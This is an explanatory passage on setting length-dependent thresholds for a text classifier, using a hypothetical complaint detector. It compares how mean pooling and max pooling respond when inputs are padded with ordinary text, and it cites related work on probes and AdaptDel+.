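Added text makes inputs longer, so a developer might set a different classification threshold for each input length. This takes little compute and requires no retraining. How much it helps depends on the pooling rule.

In a hypothetical mean-pooled complaint detector, ordinary tokens score −0.4 on average, and a complaint contains 40 tokens that average 1.2. Individual token scores vary independently around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so an average over N tokens has a standard deviation of 2/√N. The table compares ordinary mail with complaints padded with ordinary text to the same length.

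| Total tokens | Average score of complaints | Average score of ordinary mail | Threshold halfway between | Misses and false alarms at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.200 | −0.400 | 0.400 | 0.6% each |
| 400 | −0.240 | −0.400 | −0.320 | 21% each |
| 4,000 | −0.384 | −0.400 | −0.392 | 40% each |

A threshold of 0.4 works well for 40-token messages but misses almost every complaint in the 400-token inputs. Lowering it to −0.32 for those inputs reduces the miss rate to 21% but raises the false alarm rate to 21%. No threshold can restore the original separation between complaints and ordinary mail, because the difference between their scores shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the input length, while the random variation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

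Adjusting the threshold for length works much better when the classifier uses the maximum of the token scores. Suppose the token scores of ordinary mail are independent and follow a bell curve. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average for 40 tokens, 4.1 for 400 and 4.6 for 4,000. If the developer keeps the 40-token threshold, the false alarm rate on 4,000-token inputs is 63%. Raising the threshold with length brings the rate back to 1%. The classifier still gives a positive label to a complaint with a token 5 standard deviations above the average, and misses only complaints with weaker evidence.

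Kramár and colleagues chose every probe's threshold on short prompts. Setting thresholds by prompt length might have reduced false alarms from their maximum probes, but it would probably have helped the mean-pooled probe less, because dilution had left so little of the signal in its scores.

No published study appears to test length-specific thresholds against added text. The closest work is AdaptDel+, a second method from Huang and colleagues, which groups texts by length and chooses a deletion rate for each group. A developer could choose a threshold for each group in the same way, but would need enough labelled examples in every group, including long inputs that contain short complaints. If most of the long examples are complaints from beginning to end, the threshold will be too high for a short complaint followed by a long footer.

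Using a separate threshold for each length group can also introduce errors. If long emails in the validation data happen to be complaints more often than short ones, choosing thresholds to minimise total errors will lower the threshold for long emails, and the classifier will treat length as evidence of a complaint. Setting each group's threshold to give a fixed false positive rate avoids this. One added word can also move an input into the next group and flip its label even if its score stays the same, so a threshold that changes smoothly with length is safer.

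A threshold that depends on length, like any other threshold, cannot make up for truncation. It also cannot correct the scattered flips that short additions cause, because two additions of the same length can move the same message's score in opposite directions.
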